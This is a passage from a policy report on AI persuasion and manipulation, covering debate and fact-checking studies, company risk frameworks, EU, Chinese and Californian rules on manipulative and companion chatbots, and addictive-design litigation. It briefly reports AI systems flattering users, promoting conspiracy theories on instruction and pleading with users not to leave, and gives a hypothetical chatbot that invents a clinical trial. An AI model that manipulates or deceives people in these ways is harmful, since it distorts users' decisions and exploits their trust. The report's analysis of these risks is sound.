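An AI could answer a persuader's message instead of filtering it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly chosen side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using little-known developments in science and technology. Their experiments had 507 human participants in total.

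| What people judged | AI help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Two opposing AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Two opposing AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The opposing AIs helped in both studies, but the single adviser did not help in either. Even among people who had at first judged a COVID-19 claim correctly, only 49.3 per cent kept the correct answer after the single adviser argued against it.

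Debate still leaves many errors. The people in the science experiment were choosing between two statements, so their accuracy of 57.6 per cent was not much better than guessing. The debaters were also copies of the same model, and one of them always defended the truth. Outside an experiment, the persuader may have the stronger AI, or both sides may be wrong.

An AI filter could also judge the debate for its owner and pass on only the verdict. Carro and colleagues found little support for this. With a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the weaker AI judges did not improve nearly as much as humans did. On this evidence, a filter should show its owner both sides instead of picking the winner.

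People believe AI fact-checkers' verdicts whether they are right or wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots built to lean left or right. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about as much when the chatbot wrongly called it false. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points when a chatbot wrongly called it true. The chatbots were right about 80 to 91 per cent of the time.

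An AI filter can also mislead people by casting doubt on true claims. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT 3.5 identified 90 per cent of false headlines, but called 20 per cent of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65 per cent. People who relied on a filter like that would avoid most false claims but would come to doubt nearly everything they read.

### Who controls the filter

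Whoever sets up a filter decides what its user hears and doubts. A company that sells advertising might let its partners' messages through, and a pastor might have the filter treat every argument against the faith as manipulation. Running the filter on a separate, openly available model, as *AI Watchdog* does, reduces the danger that a company will favor its partners. If the model ran on the user's computer, the user also wouldn't have to share private conversations with a company.

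Letting people choose their own filter does not prevent one-sidedness. When He and colleagues let participants choose a fact-checker, 88.8 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. However, a left-leaning chatbot could change a conservative's mind about a headline almost as well as a right-leaning one, so the choice may matter less than it seems as long as the checkers are mostly accurate. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that control should be spread among many personal AI systems because a few central ones would undermine people's ownership of their views. Spreading control would prevent everyone from making the same mistake at once, but it would also give each group of like-minded people its own filter.

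Long use may weaken the abilities that a filter is supposed to protect. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge real and fake news over a month. Participants were 21 per cent more accurate while an AI helped them. On new items without help, they did 15.3 per cent worse in the fourth week than at the start. The study was small, and its AI gave people the answer instead of teaching them how to check. If the result holds up, people who use a filter for years may become less able to notice when it is wrong.

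*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a formal model to describe a related problem, in which an AI supplies some fraction of what a person learns about the world. As that fraction grows, the person's values respond more slowly to changes in the world and follow the AI's values more closely. This result comes from equations rather than measurements of people, but it describes the children in Shlegeris's enclaves fairly well.

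A filter helps isolate an enclave when it blocks messages for their conclusions rather than their persuasive tactics. Outsiders could test for this by sending it pairs of messages that use the same tactics for opposite conclusions. A filter that blocks a frightening sermon against the community's beliefs should also block an equally frightening one in their favour. The pastor's filter would fail this test, but even passing it wouldn't resolve Dai's worry, because a filter could treat both sides equally and still block every surprising argument. Filters would therefore be safer if they explained messages rather than deleting them, and kept anything they withheld where the owner could read it later, with someone else's help if necessary.

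## What companies and governments restrict

A filter protects only the people who install it, but companies can limit what their own models do, and governments can limit what companies sell. By December 2026 both had written many rules. Most covered children's use of particular products, and few addressed how adults form beliefs.

### Persuasion as a severe risk

In 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion among four dangerous capabilities that it would measure before releasing a model. A high enough score could block the release. At the top level, "Critical", a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

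The company dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be on that list, a capability has to pass five tests:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. The company can measure it.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
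4. Nobody could have caused that harm in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company handles the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. Output from OpenAI's own model o3 also disputed it and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

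Persuasion meets the measurability criterion, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people. It fits the last criterion less well. If an AI adviser gradually changed whom millions of people trusted, the harm would not occur on any particular day, though it might be very hard to reverse. The criteria suit weapons better than slow influence, so if persuasion fails them, that is weak evidence that it is safe.

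Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings (definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company would then have to consider extra security and limits on the model's release. The threshold is still in version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, but Google DeepMind (2026) calls it exploratory.

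The Gemini experiments described earlier are part of this work. Akbulut and colleagues gave some participants information without an AI, had others talk to a model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, and had a third group talk to a model told to use manipulative tactics. They then measured people's attitudes and gave them a chance to act. The tests covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, and the results differed between topics and countries. A model that seems harmless when discussing one topic may therefore need testing on another.

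Google decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. The threshold is defined in terms of misuse, so it fits a propagandist better than a company whose chatbot learns to flatter people because they like being flattered.

### How European rules brought manipulation back

OpenAI has since brought persuasion back under the name harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names the same four risks, which suggests that European rules influenced the change.

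The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess this risk in their most capable models, decide how much risk is acceptable, reduce it where necessary and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every company with such a model to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't.

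The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold works better for weapons than for persuasion. A campaign could use a model far below the threshold, such as the small Llama model that was trained for persuasion and matched a version of GPT-4o.

### What models are supposed to do

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for their models' behaviour and use them in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to pursue an agenda of their own by manipulating users, hiding relevant facts or emphasising one side. Models may write general political arguments, but not material meant to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. They should also support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance.

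Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence as suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to find out. This is close to the endorsement test. The constitution applies a similar standard to reliance, which it accepts if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming. A person who relies on Claude for emotional support may also need support from other people.

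These rules cover subtler influence than most laws do, including the selective use of evidence. They apply in every conversation, but the companies judge their own compliance, and training does not reliably make models follow the rules. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. Claude Opus 4.6, released after the constitution, still promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to. The rules also do not bind anyone who downloads an open model and retrains it.

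### Article 5 and the heart patient

Part of this is law in the EU, where Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Suppose the heart patient from the first part of this report lives in France and has booked her operation. She asks a supplement company's chatbot for advice. The chatbot invents a clinical trial in which the company's capsules worked as well as surgery. She cancels the operation and has a heart attack.

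| What Article 5 requires | In her case |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system | The company runs the chatbot |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | It invented a trial |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing an informed decision | She weighed the operation against false evidence |
| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | She had already booked the operation |
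| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | She had a heart attack |

The case would be weaker if the facts were slightly different. If the chatbot had used only true but selected facts, the company would argue that it had deceived nobody. If the invented trial had persuaded her to have an operation she needed, there might be no significant harm. And if the chatbot had only convinced her that surgeons are corrupt, without affecting any decision, the ban would probably not apply, because Article 5 protects people's beliefs only when a harmful decision follows.

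A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It does not clearly protect someone who is frightened and alone late at night, although people may be easiest to manipulate in that state.

The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break it even if nobody planned the deception. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But they have to find the cases first, and people who don't know a chatbot has deceived them have no reason to complain.

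### Companions and dependence

Lawmakers have paid more attention to companion chatbots, partly because of teenagers' deaths. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. Some concern Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Character.AI settled several cases in January 2026.

| Rule | What it applies to | Main requirements | Enforcement |
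|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures, in force since July 2026 | Services that imitate human personality in continuing emotional interaction | No content for minors that could encourage unsafe acts, extreme emotions or harmful habits | The Cyberspace Administration and other government departments |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | A notice that the chatbot is an AI if users could be misled; a suicide protocol; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
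| California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026 | Companion chatbots, with most duties falling on those open to children | Age checks, or child protections for everyone; risk assessments and independent audits; default limits on children's use | Civil liability |

China's measures come closest to treating emotional dependence as a problem in itself. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes the protections for minors, but the rules also cover services for adults. The regulator's December 2025 draft included a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and a ban on obstructing users who wanted to leave. That ban would probably have applied to the AI companions in De Freitas and colleagues' study that pleaded with users to stay.

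An earlier version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) would have prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits, but the final law does neither. SB 1119, named Adam's Law after a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, brings back the audits and replaces the older rules for minors. By default, children will be limited to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Chatbots will send them no push notifications and, with some exceptions for those aged 16 or over, will not remember earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these defaults, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

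Time limits may do little to reduce attachment. In the British trial, adults grew more attached to a warm chatbot by talking to it for five to ten minutes each weekday, far below California's limit for children. Notices that a chatbot is an AI are also unlikely to help much, because nearly everyone in the labelling experiment already knew that. Turning off memory looks more promising because it makes a continuing relationship harder to build, but no trial has shown that it reduces dependence.

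NPR found that technology companies helped draft many of the state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. The state laws give almost no protection to adults who rely on a general assistant for their judgements.

NPR reported in September 2026 that no federal law governed AI systems. Several bills would change this for children. One of them, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to worries about "unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A Senate committee has advanced four proposals on chatbots and addictive design. They differ from a package the House had already passed. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators call the House package "toothless".

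Some critics think the states are already doing too much. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that bans and age checks failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. The concern about losing useful tools has some merit, because companion chatbots do relieve loneliness in some people. But parental controls work only if parents notice a problem, and they don't help adults.

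### Addictive design on trial

For years, American technology companies defeated lawsuits by citing Section 230, a 1996 law that shields them from liability for what users post. In a Los Angeles trial that ended in March 2026, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman called Kaley avoided this defence by suing over the design of Instagram and YouTube, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

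They had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that the apps were the sole cause of her depression (Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). Meta blamed her turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent (CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed.

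The jury decided one person's case, and not unanimously, so the verdict does not settle the science. There is strong evidence that people use these products more than they intend, but the evidence that the extra use causes depression is much less clear. Paying adults to cut down did not clearly make them less depressed, though this result may not apply to children who started using YouTube at six.

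Settlements have changed more than the verdict has. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to end claims by 47 states. It also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Later reports put the total at up to $18 billion, with nearly every state and territory included. Part of the deal depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). This condition addresses the risk that a company will lose users to a rival if it alone makes its app less absorbing.

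Meta also settled with both plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles trial, which left Snap as the only defendant. Thousands of other cases are pending. Settlements spare companies further verdicts, but they mean courts issue fewer rulings on which features are unlawful.

In September, California enacted laws that address some of the same complaints. AB 1709 prohibits platforms from giving under-16s infinite scroll, autoplay or personalised feeds. AB 2 allows penalties of up to $1 million per child against companies that negligently harm children (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*). Industry groups objected that AB 1709 could cut teenagers off from friends and family.

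### Viewing time as a signal

The European Union can act before anyone proves an injury in court. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules, and in July it made a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram.

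In November, the Commission made a further finding against TikTok about the "rabbit hole", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. It found that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want to see less of. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

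This proposal goes further than a time limit because it would change what the system learns to do. A feed that can't use viewing time can't directly learn which videos keep a lonely person scrolling. It might still learn from likes and shares, which can also reward anger, so the regulator would have to test what the feed promoted with these signals.

None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false", and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, expected a major test of the law. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $11 billion if the company reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

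On 11 November 2026, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover many smaller services. It would ban various manipulative interfaces and let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states have agreed to it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes members of the Parliament who want addictive features to be off unless users turn them on. One argued that a switch hidden in the settings leaves responsibility with the users whose choices the design undermines.

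The research on self-control supports part of this criticism. Most people who were offered daily time limits used them, but they usually couldn't override them immediately. A setting that people can reverse immediately may help much less.

The proposal also mainly covers consumer transactions and interfaces, but an AI assistant can steer someone in a short, pleasant conversation without endless scrolling. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people adequately when they deal with AI agents.

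### The free speech objection

Political speech exists largely to persuade people, so a rule against persuasion could threaten free speech. A government that can punish manipulative arguments may decide that its opponents' arguments are manipulative. Governments can easily mix user protection with other aims. China's regulator, for example, says its rules for AI companions will protect users and also "safeguard national security" (Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026)). A rule against persuasion could also stop adults from hearing an AI make the best case for an unpopular view, even if they want to.

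American courts take the free-speech objection seriously. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as protected expression, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a family's lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The family later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

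Supporters of regulation reply that a rule can restrict methods of influence regardless of the views being promoted. The Los Angeles jury judged autoplay, for example, without ruling on the content of any video. A ban on using viewing time as a signal would treat left-wing and right-wing posts alike. Fraud laws already punish people who invent clinical trials to sell pills, and few people consider them censorship. Manipulation also interferes with the listener's freedom of thought, which free speech is partly meant to protect.

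The reply is convincing for product design and commercial deception, but much weaker for political arguments that use true facts selectively, because an official would have to decide which omissions were unfair. For those arguments, requiring chatbots to disclose their instructions is safer because it weakens the persuasion without banning any argument, though companies may still object to being forced to disclose them.

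### Why these rules do not reach enclaves

Nearly all of these measures limit exposure to AI products. The pastor's congregation could comply with them and still isolate itself, because its AI doesn't have to lie, its adult members have agreed to the filters, and a court might find no significant harm if members are happy and devout. California's companion law exempts certain educational chatbots, which might include the tutor that never mentions evolution. It also lets parents switch off companion chatbots for children under 16. That could protect a child from a predatory chatbot, but it could also remove one of the few ways a child in an enclave might hear outside views.

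The Commission's complaint about TikTok comes closest to requiring variety, because it criticizes the company for showing users too much of the same material. But the complaint concerns videos that may harm people's mental health and applies only to people who use TikTok.

To open an enclave, a government would have to require some contact with other views, which conflicts with parental rights and religious freedom. American courts have recently strengthened both. Children have more of a claim of their own under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives them a right to seek and receive information, including from diverse sources, but also protects parents' right to guide them on religion. Nearly every country has ratified it, but the United States has not.

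In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), Christian parents who wanted to teach their children at home challenged Germany's requirement that children attend school. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint. It accepted that Germany could try to prevent "parallel societies" from forming, and noted that the parents could still teach their religion after school and at weekends.

Compulsory schooling guarantees children contact with teachers and classmates, who are harder to filter out than a website, without regulating what an AI may teach at home. It also gives the state great power over families, and a government hostile to a minority could use it to erase that minority's beliefs. The risk depends on who controls the schools and whether parents can challenge what they teach.
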